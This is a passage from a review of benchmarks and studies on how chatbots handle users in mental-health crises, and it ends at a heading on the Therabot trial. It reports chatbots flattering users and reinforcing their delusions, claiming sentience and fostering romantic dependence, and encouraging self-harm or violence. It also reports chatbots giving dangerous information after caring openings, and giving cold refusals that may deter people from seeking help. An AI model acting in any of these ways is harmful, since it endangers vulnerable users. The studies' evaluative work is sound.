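A test of emotional understanding might well have ruled out the weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 41.2% overall and met only 20.2% of the recognition criteria. This isn't certain, because a model may recognise distress without saying so, and the clinicians disagreed about whether silent recognition should count. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large appear in both AttuneBench and DistressBench, which is too few models to show whether scores on the two benchmarks are correlated.

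### Missing distress that nobody spells out

A man who has been depressed for months writes that he has found a good home for his dog, paid back his sister and feels calmer than he has all year. Congratulating him would be warm, but a clinician would want to ask him directly about suicide, because people who have decided to die sometimes put their affairs in order and feel calm afterwards.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, looked for failures of this sort in five models from 2024 and 2025, several of them small, inexpensive versions. They took 2,044 messages from public mental-health datasets and sent each to every model three times, with no earlier conversation and no instructions. GPT-4o mini, one of the five, marked the 30,660 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). On a sample of replies, its marks were within one point of a human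 expert's 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two experts.

The average marks were high, from 4.55 to 4.94, but they are a poor measure of how the models handled dangerous cases because about 60% of the messages showed no crisis. The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. On messages about self-harm, 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies were harmful, while GPT-5 nano's share was at most 1.2% in any category.

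The models were generally reliable when people said plainly that they were suicidal. They did worse when someone asked, without giving a reason, for information that could be used for self-harm. They sometimes answered such requests as general-knowledge questions, even though models could label the same kind of message as a sign of crisis when asked to classify it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues base this on reading the replies rather than on a separate score for indirect messages, so it is hard to say how much worse the models did.

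Some of the worst replies sounded caring. Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout often began by expressing concern or suggesting a professional, then supplied the dangerous information anyway. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues call this an illusion of empathy and worry that a user in crisis may take the opening as validation while still getting the information they asked for.

A colder reply isn't necessarily safer for the user. GPT-4o mini often told people in crisis that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed, then gave generic advice to find a professional. That avoids giving dangerous information, but it may discourage someone from asking for help again. About 27% of its replies to suicidal messages fell in the middle of the scale, largely for this reason.

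Chatbots should not treat every ambiguous message as an emergency, either. When one expert in the study labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another expert saw no crisis about half the time. With so little information, it is often sensible to ask a question. The study tested only a single reply to each message, so it could not show what the models would have done with the answer.

According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, the Seattle company Mpathic tested six leading models in May 2026 on longer conversations about suicide. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long, with both explicit and subtle signs of risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, and GPT-5.2 was the most consistent at avoiding harmful replies. The models generally handled explicit risk better than subtle risk, and the quality of their advice tended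 to fall as conversations went on.

All six models did worse on a second set of conversations about eating disorders. People with eating disorders may describe their behaviour as discipline, fitness or healthy eating, and a chatbot trained to be helpful can easily encourage a goal that is harming them. The Axios report gives no scores for the models, so the size of the difference is unclear. Mpathic earns money by advising leading AI companies on this kind of behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem exists. But its findings match those of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, who used different messages and mostly different models.

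Emotional benchmarks are more likely to detect a model's failure to recognize indirect distress than a recognition-action gap, because some, including the test by Lv and colleagues, have items on hidden emotions. A model that failed those items would be a poor choice for a crisis service.

The man who gave away his dog is a harder case. He feels calm and would tell a researcher so, which means a model that predicted "calm" would be right. But for someone with his history, calm might be a sign of danger, and spotting that takes clinical knowledge more than emotional understanding. The same is true of someone who is proud of how little they have eaten. A request for information may contain no emotion to recognise, so a benchmark built from emotional scenes is unlikely to include it.

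### Agreeing with a harmful belief

Telling someone "it must be frightening to think your neighbours are watching you" acknowledges their fear, while telling them "you're right to trust your instincts about those people" endorses their belief. The two can sound equally supportive, and a frightened person may well prefer the second.

A chatbot's endorsement does more damage when it is repeated. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are watching him, and he assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. Each agreeing reply then doubles his odds, so five replies raise them from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not he was right, the replies are not evidence, and he should still be at 10%.

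This could still happen if the chatbot never said anything false, or if the man knew that chatbots tend to agree with people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested both remedies in a mathematical model of users who reason perfectly from the evidence they are given, and neither stopped the spiral. A chatbot can presumably still mislead such a user by choosing which true things to mention. The model shows that spirals are possible even for careful reasoners, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

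*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had ended in psychological harm, by their own or their family's account. The logs contain 391,562 messages, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o. All 19 participants showed signs of delusional thinking, such as belief in a faster-than-light discovery or in a conscious chatbot, and one died by suicide.

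A language model labelled every message, and its agreement with the researchers (0.57) was close to their agreement with one another (0.61). More than 70% of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic, a broad category that includes summarising what the user has said, which therapists also do. But in 37.5% of their messages the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, which no therapist would do habitually.

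Attachment grew in a similar way. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Affection may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to become affectionate. Either way, someone who believes a conscious being loves them has a strong reason to return and may have less time for other people.

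Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of these cases but discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56.4%. In 9.9% they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. They did worse when users expressed violent thoughts towards others, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33%. The chatbots were not wrong to acknowledge users' feelings, since Moore and colleagues point out that talking about suicidal or violent thoughts can help people, provided the listener doesn't join in with the fantasy.

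These 19 people came to the researchers' attention because something had gone badly wrong, many through a support group. Warmth and agreement were abundant in their conversations, which ended in harm, but the logs can't show how common such spirals are, or whether the chatbot caused the delusion or reinforced one that had already begun.

Researchers can't ethically expose people with psychosis to a chatbot that might make them worse, but they can use a language model to simulate them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes an audit called SIM-VAIL that did this. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement, reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each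 of the 30 resulting simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

A model judge rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10. Its ratings correlated at 0.49 with those of 27 clinicians. That correlation is modest, but it is higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply. The clinicians also rated the conversations as broadly realistic, averaging 4.15 out of 5.

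The replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, especially quickly with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that ordinary supportiveness reinforces whatever keeps each condition going. Someone in a manic episode is already overconfident and in a hurry, so enthusiasm about their business plan pushes them further. Someone who fears abandonment may find comfort in a chatbot that promises always to be there, and come to rely on it. The same chatbots' replies were significantly less concerning with simulated users who had no mental-health problem, so a test with healthy volunteers could easily miss the danger.

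Ratings for "concerning behaviour" were lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder and for users who mainly wanted reassurance. This is somewhat surprising, because repeated reassurance can feed obsessive fears. The chatbots may have handled these users well, or the harm may be too subtle to produce a high rating within ten turns.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether a spiral could be interrupted. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. This is fairly strong evidence that a chatbot's own earlier replies influence what it says next. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues similarly argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that assessors should follow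 the course of a conversation instead of judging only where it ends.

SIM-VAIL probably overstates how often ordinary users would have such conversations, because its simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a failure. The same is true of 20 longer transcripts that Rein and colleagues published alongside DistressBench. In each, a human tester spent about 40 exchanges trying to get unsafe behaviour from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They succeeded in 18 of the 20. The most common failure was flattering or agreeing with someone in crisis (15 transcripts), followed by encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing psychosis (10 each). The testers chose situations they expected to work, so 18 out of 20 is not a failure rate for real users. The transcripts do show that the main DistressBench score, which is based on conversations of one to five user messages, is weak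 evidence of how a model behaves in much longer ones.

An emotional benchmark might well reward this failure if, like AttuneBench, it treats the reply the user preferred as the right one. A man who believes his neighbours are watching him is likely to prefer a chatbot that agrees with him. AttuneBench's conversations are also probably too short for a delusional spiral to develop far.

A text-only test could catch this failure if its makers scored what the replies endorse and used longer conversations. Paech, who created EQ-Bench, has built a separate test of this kind, in which a model judge checks simulated conversations for behaviours such as reinforcing delusions. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) report in *DelusionEval* that every model Paech tested reinforced delusions to some degree.

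### Do newer models still do this?

In 2025, some of the same researchers reported in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* that chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental-health conditions and responded badly in realistic therapy conversations, for instance by encouraging delusional thinking. Newer models do better, though not consistently.

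For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users who had experienced delusions. They gave each excerpt to current models one user message at a time and checked each new reply for 16 behaviours. In the relevant excerpts, 86.2% of the chatbots' original replies contained delusional content, such as endorsement of an impossible belief, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies.

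That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they gave the same excerpts to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its figure was 50.3%. The fall from there to about 16% for GPT-5.4 is still a large improvement. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original logs.

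Other models improved less. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1% of replies, more than the smaller Flash-Lite at 56.0%. One version of Grok 4.20 reached about 70%. Extra reasoning before replying made no reliable difference to GPT-5.4. In SIM-VAIL, too, newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 out of 10, close to the minimum, and the next best, GPT-5, scored 3.02. Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users and rated individual replies, so Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated its test with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still the lowest.

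A longer conversation history makes even newer models less safe. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. For GPT-5.4, a longer history also led to more delusional content. The effect remained after they controlled for how often the earlier replies had contained the same behaviour.

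Real products may do better or worse than these figures. Moore and colleagues and Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models through developer access, without the instructions, filters and memory of past chats that a consumer app may add. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that compares developer access with chat interfaces, notes that researchers almost never test the interfaces people use. Moore and colleagues also caution that a good result on DelusionEval is not evidence of clinical safety, because the test covers 18 users and mainly one kind of harm.

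Two models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, were tested on both AttuneBench and DelusionEval. On AttuneBench, Opus 4.7 was the best of eleven models at picking the reply that people preferred, while GPT-5.4 slightly favoured the replies they liked less. In DelusionEval, however, Opus 4.7 fostered a personal bond with the user in 27.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.4. With only two models, this pattern could easily be chance. Both datasets are public, so a developer could test a dozen models on both to see whether those that best predict what users like are also the most likely to encourage dependence.

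## How far do benchmarks built by clinicians close the gap?

Clinicians have helped build tests of how models handle crises, including DistressBench and several others that appeared in 2026. In most of these, the model holds a whole conversation with a simulated user, as in the SIM-VAIL audit. The results are much better evidence about safety than an AttuneBench score, but they depend on rubrics, simulated users and model judges, each of which can go wrong.

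### How such a test works

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, describe one of the largest of these tests, which they released in September. It works roughly like this:

1. A panel decides what good conduct looks like. The ten members included clinicians, people who had been patients and two AI developers. They met about once a fortnight and wrote a rubric with 47 components in seven groups.
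2. The researchers write vignettes, or short case descriptions. They started from the accounts of people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, partner violence or substance misuse, then varied 122 characteristics such as past risk and willingness to seek help. The test uses 200 vignettes, of which 160 involve at least one of these dangers.
3. GPT-4o plays the person in each vignette and talks to the model under test for up to 20 turns, revealing the danger gradually.
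4. A model judge, also GPT-4o, marks the transcript. Most items earn 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "partly" and 0 for "no". Items that the conversation never reached don't count.
5. Clinicians mark a sample of transcripts to check the judge. Six of them marked 151, with at least three clinicians for each.

Suppose the simulated user is a man who has slept badly since his wife left. A few messages later he mentions drinking before work, and later he says he doesn't expect to be around for his daughter's birthday. A model could sympathise with every message without ever asking how much he drinks or what he meant about the birthday. It would score well for supportive conversation but badly for exploring risk.

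### What K-Bench found

Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models in 125 configurations. A configuration is a model with particular instructions and a particular amount of reasoning before it replies. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| What the rubric measures | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive conversation | 87.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Clinical judgement (recognising and interpreting the danger) | 77.0 | 99.8 | 100 |
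| Risk exploration (asking about it) | 22.1 | 79.9 | 93.1 |
| Combined risk (clinical judgement and risk exploration) | 52.4 | 89.7 | 96.1 |

Nearly every configuration gave supportive replies and detected that something was wrong. The replies differed in the quality of their questions about matters such as how immediate the danger was, what had happened before and what was keeping the person safe.

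The lowest score for risk exploration exaggerates the differences among models a developer would consider. It almost certainly belongs to Granite 4.0 H Micro, a small IBM model whose two configurations came last by a wide margin. All the others scored above 81 on combined risk. The combined score is close to the average of risk exploration and clinical judgement, and almost all models scored near 100 on clinical judgement, so a combined score of 81 implies about 62 for exploration.

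Seven configurations of four models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) scored above 95 on combined risk. By the same arithmetic, they scored at least about 90 for exploration. The average overall score was nearly the same for vignettes in which the person was in imminent danger (96.4) as for low-severity ones (96.8).

These results count against a simple version of the claim that a supportive model may be unsafe. Overall scores correlated with combined-risk scores at 0.883, so a developer who picked a model with a high overall score would usually get one that handled risk well. Part of this correlation arises because the overall score includes the marks for risk. Granite's two very low results also raise the correlation, but the rank correlation, which outliers affect less, was still 0.808.

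The overall score is less helpful for choosing between models with similar overall scores. One configuration of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97.67 overall and one of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.61, but their combined-risk scores were 87.33 and 94.21.

K-Bench's overall score also comes from a clinical rubric, so the correlation doesn't show whether an emotional benchmark would predict safety equally well. Only four models appear in both K-Bench and AttuneBench, too few to show a pattern in either direction. GPT-5.4 slightly favoured the replies that AttuneBench's participants liked less, yet it scored 93 to 94 on combined risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro was somewhat better at predicting what those participants liked and scored 86 to 90.

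Changing a model's instructions could affect its score a lot. Vowels and colleagues compared a minimal prompt with one that asked the model to be a warm, reflective listener. The second prompt raised the combined-risk score in 24 of 61 matched pairs and lowered it in 37. Granite gained 18 points and one configuration of Haiku 4.5 gained six, while one configuration of Nemotron 3 Super lost six. The second prompt also asked models to let risk emerge in conversation instead of screening for it, which may explain some of the losses. A developer who writes new instructions therefore can't rely on the leaderboard score for that model. Extra reasoning also lowered the score in 21 of 30 pairs.

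### How much have newer models improved?

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published a larger evaluation in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants, about four for each pairing. The users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many represented difficult cases. Transluce used language models to check the conversations for 14 behaviours, which it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory.

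The models date from May 2024 to July 2026, and the newer ones did better. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions and mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users reach human support more often. Moore and colleagues found a similar fall in delusional content using excerpts from real conversations, so the improvement is probably real. But the newest models vary widely, and a developer might still pick one that reinforces delusions or mania in about a third of such conversations.

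Many of the remaining failures occur when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. For example, when someone who has been describing their own despair asks for help with a story about the last day of a man in the same circumstances, recent models often write it. In a few cases they also helped with farewell notes to relatives. Transluce treats the creative writing as a grey area, which seems right, since many people write about suicide for good reasons and a refusal could hurt them.

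Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply. A model might urge the user to seek support and still write the requested farewell note. Older models were more likely to produce the harmful material without expressing any concern. The newer replies are an improvement, but a rubric that adds up marks may score them well despite the note, because they earn credit for urging the user to seek support. Transluce avoids this problem by reporting a separate rate for each behaviour.

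Transluce also examined whether consumer apps are safer than the models behind them. Most researchers, including Vowels and colleagues, test models only through developer access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Apart from banners pointing to crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer.

This makes results from developer access more useful, at least for these three companies, because a bad result is unlikely to disappear when the model is used in the app. However, the comparison could not include older models that the apps no longer offer. Users of GPT-4o may have had different safeguards, so the figures of 69% to 82% may not match their experience. A specialised mental-health app could differ from the underlying model by much more, because it adds its own instructions and filters.

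### Three other tests

**VERA-MH** (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) comes from Spring Health, a mental-health company, and covers only suicide risk. It recommends using 100 simulated users, ten of them at no risk, who each have two conversations of up to 30 turns. A model judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes/no, in five areas: detecting possible risk, confirming it by asking, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of an AI. In each area, the judge checks for the most serious failure first and stops at the first failure it finds. Each area has its own rating, so giving the user a crisis line can't make up for harmful content elsewhere in the conversation.

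*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues) reports clinicians' ratings of 90 conversations from an earlier version, in which the chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Only 1.5% of the ratings for detecting risk were "high potential for harm", given because the chatbot had missed a warning sign, but 53.3% of the ratings for confirming risk were, because the chatbot never established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. K-Bench shows the same weakness in newer models, to a lesser degree. In September 2026, Spring Health (2026) invited public comment on a second rubric, for users at risk of harm from other people.

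OpenAI developed **MentalHealthBench** with help from more than 80 licensed mental-health experts, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI argues that most earlier tests concentrate on emergencies, whereas people also ask chatbots about everyday stress, difficult relationships and how to support someone else. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 invented conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria.

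***HealthBench-Psych*** contains 610 mental-health conversations that researchers and clinicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston selected from the 5,000 in OpenAI's HealthBench. Each of 20 models wrote one reply to each conversation, and three model judges graded the replies against physician-written rubrics. Five models tied for the lead, with scores between 0.610 and 0.627 out of 1. In three model families, the newest release scored lower than its predecessor. For example, Kimi K3 scored 0.568, while Kimi K2.6 scored 0.627. The clinicians classed only 19 of the 610 conversations as mainly about suicide or self-harm, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how models respond in crises.

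### Do the tests agree about which models are best?

Nine models clearly appear in both *HealthBench-Psych* and K-Bench. The K-Bench figures below are for each model's configuration with the highest overall score:

| Model | *HealthBench-Psych* | K-Bench overall | K-Bench combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.627 | 98.4 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.624 | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.612 | 94.5 | 88.8 |
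| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.591 | 98.6 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.538 | 97.6 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.457 | 97.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.446 | 95.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.441 | 98.5 | 93.4 |

The rank correlation between *HealthBench-Psych* and K-Bench is only about 0.2 for the overall score and 0.4 for combined risk. Grok 4.5 tied for the lead on *HealthBench-Psych*, but its two K-Bench configurations came 116th and 123rd of 125. Haiku 4.5 was 18th of 20 on *HealthBench-Psych*, and its best K-Bench configuration was 14th.

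With nine models, two exceptions can lower a correlation a great deal. The tests also set different tasks. One marks a single reply on subjects from medication to sleep, and the other marks how a model handles danger over a long conversation. A model could reasonably be good at one and poor at the other, so buyers learn very little from a developer's claim of a high score on "a clinician-built mental-health benchmark" until they know which benchmark it was. The scales aren't comparable either. GPT-5.5 scores 99 out of 100 on K-Bench and 0.62 out of 1 on *HealthBench-Psych*, and buyers can't tell from either score whether the model is safe enough.

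### Do clinicians agree about what is safe?

All of these tests treat clinicians' judgement as the standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent that judgement is. After practising together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists used five-point scales to rate 360 replies from four models on eight qualities, including empathy, the likelihood of harm and clarity about the chatbot's limits.

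Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor, ranging from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where 1 is perfect and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. They differed most over replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts and least over ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically reliable but small, at about a seventh of a point.

Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists applied different standards, each of them reasonable. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a cold but technically safe reply would drive them away. The third emphasised cultural context and wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did so, and this psychiatrist gave 92% of all replies a 2 for clarity about limits. Of the replies the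 first psychiatrist rated 4 on this measure, the third rated 96% a 2.

Three people are a very small sample, but Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that when the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the answers on safety, empathy and correctness were again almost evenly split. Jafari argues that averaging such ratings steers a model towards a reply that none of the experts would consider ideal.

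Clinicians seem to agree much better in the other studies. Bentley and colleagues report agreement of 0.77 after correcting for chance, and clinicians marking K-Bench transcripts gave the same answer 89.4% of the time. There are several likely reasons for the difference:

- **The questions were narrower.** It is easier to agree on whether a chatbot asked directly about suicide than on whether its empathy deserves a 3 or a 4. Belli and colleagues found that clinicians became more consistent when they worked through specific questions in a fixed order.
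- **K-Bench's figure doesn't correct for chance.** Suppose 98% of replies deserve a "yes" on some item. Two clinicians who ticked "yes" at random 98% of the time would agree on about 96% of the replies without reading any. K-Bench's clinicians agreed 98.2% of the time on clinical judgement, where nearly every model scores close to 100, but 82.1% of the time on risk exploration, where models differ more.
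- **The raters had more in common.** All six of Bentley and colleagues' raters worked for Spring Health, and they received feedback during the study. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches.
- **Strictness counted as disagreement.** Jafari and colleagues' measure penalises a rater who consistently marks lower than the others. That matters a lot when deciding whether a model is safe enough, but less when ranking models, because a strict rater lowers them all.

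A detailed rubric makes marking more consistent partly by settling disputed questions in advance. VERA-MH's rubric marks a chatbot down if it never reminds the user that it is an AI, and the third psychiatrist would do the same. The clinicians who revised DistressBench's rubrics cut the weight of such reminders to about 5%. Two groups of clinicians could each apply one of these rubrics with perfect consistency and still disagree about the same reply. High agreement therefore shows that clinicians can apply a rubric reliably, but a developer still has to ask whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

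Even with a detailed rubric, raters sometimes disagree seriously. Bentley and colleagues' three raters disagreed in about a quarter of cases, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians agreed on the severity of a suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. Clinicians also disagree when no chatbot is involved. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials in which psychiatrists could see their patients, yet their agreement on diagnoses ranged from 0.20 to 0.78.

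### Are the simulated users realistic?

Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated users with real people in 50 spoken conversations with Amanda, a mental-health chatbot. They split both sets of text into pieces of about 20 words, measured how similar the pieces were in meaning, and found that the two sets overlapped substantially.

The studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so Vowels and colleagues could compare only users who were in no danger. It is still unknown whether GPT-4o talks like a suicidal person. Excerpts of 20 words are also too short to show whether a conversation develops realistically, for example whether a person admits something too soon. It is hard to judge how close the match was without knowing how much two sets of real conversations would differ from each other.

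Bentley and colleagues instead asked clinicians, who typically rated the way simulated users presented their problems as "mostly realistic" (4 out of 5) and the way they communicated as "somewhat realistic" (3 out of 5). According to Belli and colleagues, early versions of the simulated users wrote polished paragraphs, described their own state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. New instructions made their messages shorter and let them leave when the chatbot was no longer helping, and many then left in apparent frustration.

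The simulated users also often disclosed more or less than instructed. Bentley and colleagues told each one to disclose a little, a moderate amount or a lot about their suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' ratings matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time, which is close to chance for three options. Most of the mismatches were by one level, and they ran about equally in both directions. A text product is most likely to miss real users who say little, and a developer can't assume that a test covers them well just because some simulated users were told to say little.

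The scoring rules create another problem with users who hold back. If the model asks about a danger and the user denies it, K-Bench counts the danger as absent and drops the remaining questions about it from the score. VERA-MH can likewise mark guidance to human care as "not relevant" after a denial. These rules are reasonable, since a chatbot shouldn't argue with every denial. But many people who die by suicide have recently denied suicidal thoughts, and a model that always accepts the first denial could still get a very high score.

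Transluce took a more promising approach. OpenAI and Anthropic analysed real conversations about mental health and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to refine its simulated users. These should therefore talk more like real users, including people at risk.

### Can one model mark another?

K-Bench's judge matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time, but that figure may be slightly high because it seems to include the transcripts the researchers used to tune the judge's instructions. Bentley and colleagues' main judge, also GPT-4o, agreed with their clinicians at 0.81, about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Its answers barely changed when it scored the same conversations five times.

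The model judges were less reliable at catching the worst failures. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians reached a consensus of "high potential for harm" in 106 ratings, and the judges missed between 16 and 24 of these, depending on the model used. For a safety test, these errors matter more than the overall agreement.

A judge might also favour models like itself. In K-Bench, GPT-4o is both the simulated user and the judge, and OpenAI's models hold most of the top places. The direct evidence on favouritism is fairly reassuring. *HealthBench-Psych* used judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which ranked the 20 models almost identically. After adjustment for differences in strictness, no judge reliably favoured its own company's models.

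Several judges can still make the same mistake. In the DistressBench study, many models preferred replies that included a step other replies left out only after being shown the criterion. A detailed rubric helps by giving judges the criteria, but every judge will probably miss a failure that no clinician thought to include.

A judge that worked well on older chatbots may do worse on new ones. GPT-4o's agreement with clinicians was 0.92 on its own conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3 Pro's. The other judges showed a similar pattern, so the drop probably has more to do with the replies than with GPT-4o favouring its own. Clinicians were also less consistent when the replies were longer and covered more. A sensible precaution is to have clinicians mark a few dozen transcripts from each new model before trusting the judge's scores.

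### Who builds the tests, and who trains on them?

Training a model on a published test may raise its score without improving how it handles situations the test leaves out. Vowels and colleagues try to prevent this by withholding K-Bench's vignettes, the judge's exact instructions and the transcripts, but this also means outsiders can't check whether the marking is fair. That matters because Kivira Health, whose chief technology officer co-led the study, paid for the benchmark's platform.

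VERA-MH's code and rubric are public, as are Transluce's simulated users, rubrics and transcripts. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, so a model can't memorise them, but a developer could still train the model to ask one direct question about suicide and give a crisis number. Some training of this kind would be welcome, since both are useful things to do, but it becomes a problem when the model asks the question by rote and doesn't use the answer. A developer or buyer would benefit from using one public test, to see what went wrong, and one private test, to check that the improvement extends beyond the public test.

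Developers also test their own models. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in difficult mental-health conversations. It had consulted clinicians and had data on real use that no outsider could match. But OpenAI wrote the standards, measured the result and decided what to publish, so the figure is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

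An open test makes a developer's involvement less worrying. Before using HealthBench, the Boston researchers repeated one of OpenAI's published evaluations and got 0.157, compared with OpenAI's 0.16. Kimi K2.6, from a Chinese competitor of OpenAI, scored highest on the mental-health conversations. Transluce depended on companies for access, but it has published a template of its agreements with them, so readers can judge how independent it was.

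### From good conduct to better health

Vowels and colleagues conclude that the leading models are good enough for careful use in low-risk emotional support, gathering information and spotting concerns that a person should review. They add that any clinical use needs a clear plan for what happens when the model identifies a danger. This is a reasonable reading of the scores if "good enough" refers to how the models behave in conversations like those in the test.

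Even if a model gives no dangerous reply in any of K-Bench's 160 conversations involving danger, its true rate of conversations with a dangerous reply could still be as high as 1.9%, at 95% confidence. An average score also doesn't show how failures are distributed. A model with an average of 96 might have lost a few marks in every conversation, or it might have done perfectly in 192 and failed completely in eight.

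K-Bench gives each simulated user only one conversation, in English. When several dangers emerged, some conversations reached the 20-turn limit before the model had discussed a safety plan or a referral. The scoring rules then excluded those steps, so a high score doesn't show that the model would have taken them. The tests also use only text, so they can't show whether a model would miss signs that a clinician might have seen or heard.

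The tests are most useful for ruling models out. If a model doesn't ask a simulated user about suicide after repeated hints, a developer has little reason to expect it to do better with real people, and finding this out in simulation harms nobody. A good result justifies further study, but it can't show that people will ring the crisis line, see a doctor or feel less depressed, because the users are simulated. Vowels and colleagues measured none of these outcomes and call for services to follow real users over time. If models with high and low K-Bench scores were both safe enough to use, such a study could also compare them to see whether the score predicts who gets help.

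## What do clinical trials and records of real use add?

Clinician-built tests such as K-Bench show what a chatbot writes to a simulated person, but only studies of people who use it can show whether it improves or worsens their mental health.

A trial in London's health service shows why such studies need a comparison group. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, published in March 2026, describes patients waiting for talking therapy, some of whom received Wysa, a mental-health chatbot. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points in the Wysa group and 2.59 points in the comparison group. Without the comparison group, readers might have credited Wysa with the change.

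People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many of them will feel better some weeks later whatever they do. A good trial separates this from the effect of the product. It needs:

- random assignment, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck and not because more hopeful people chose the chatbot;
- a comparison group that the researchers follow for the same length of time;
- a validated measure of symptoms, such as the PHQ-9;
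- follow-up of everyone, including people who stopped using the product;
- a record of adverse events, such as suicide attempts or hospital admissions, in both groups.

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a mental-health chatbot between May and September 2025, without a comparison group. The chatbot came from Slingshot AI, where Hull and Zhang work. A study like this can show whether people will use a product and whether their symptoms change, but not why their symptoms change.

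### The Therabot trial

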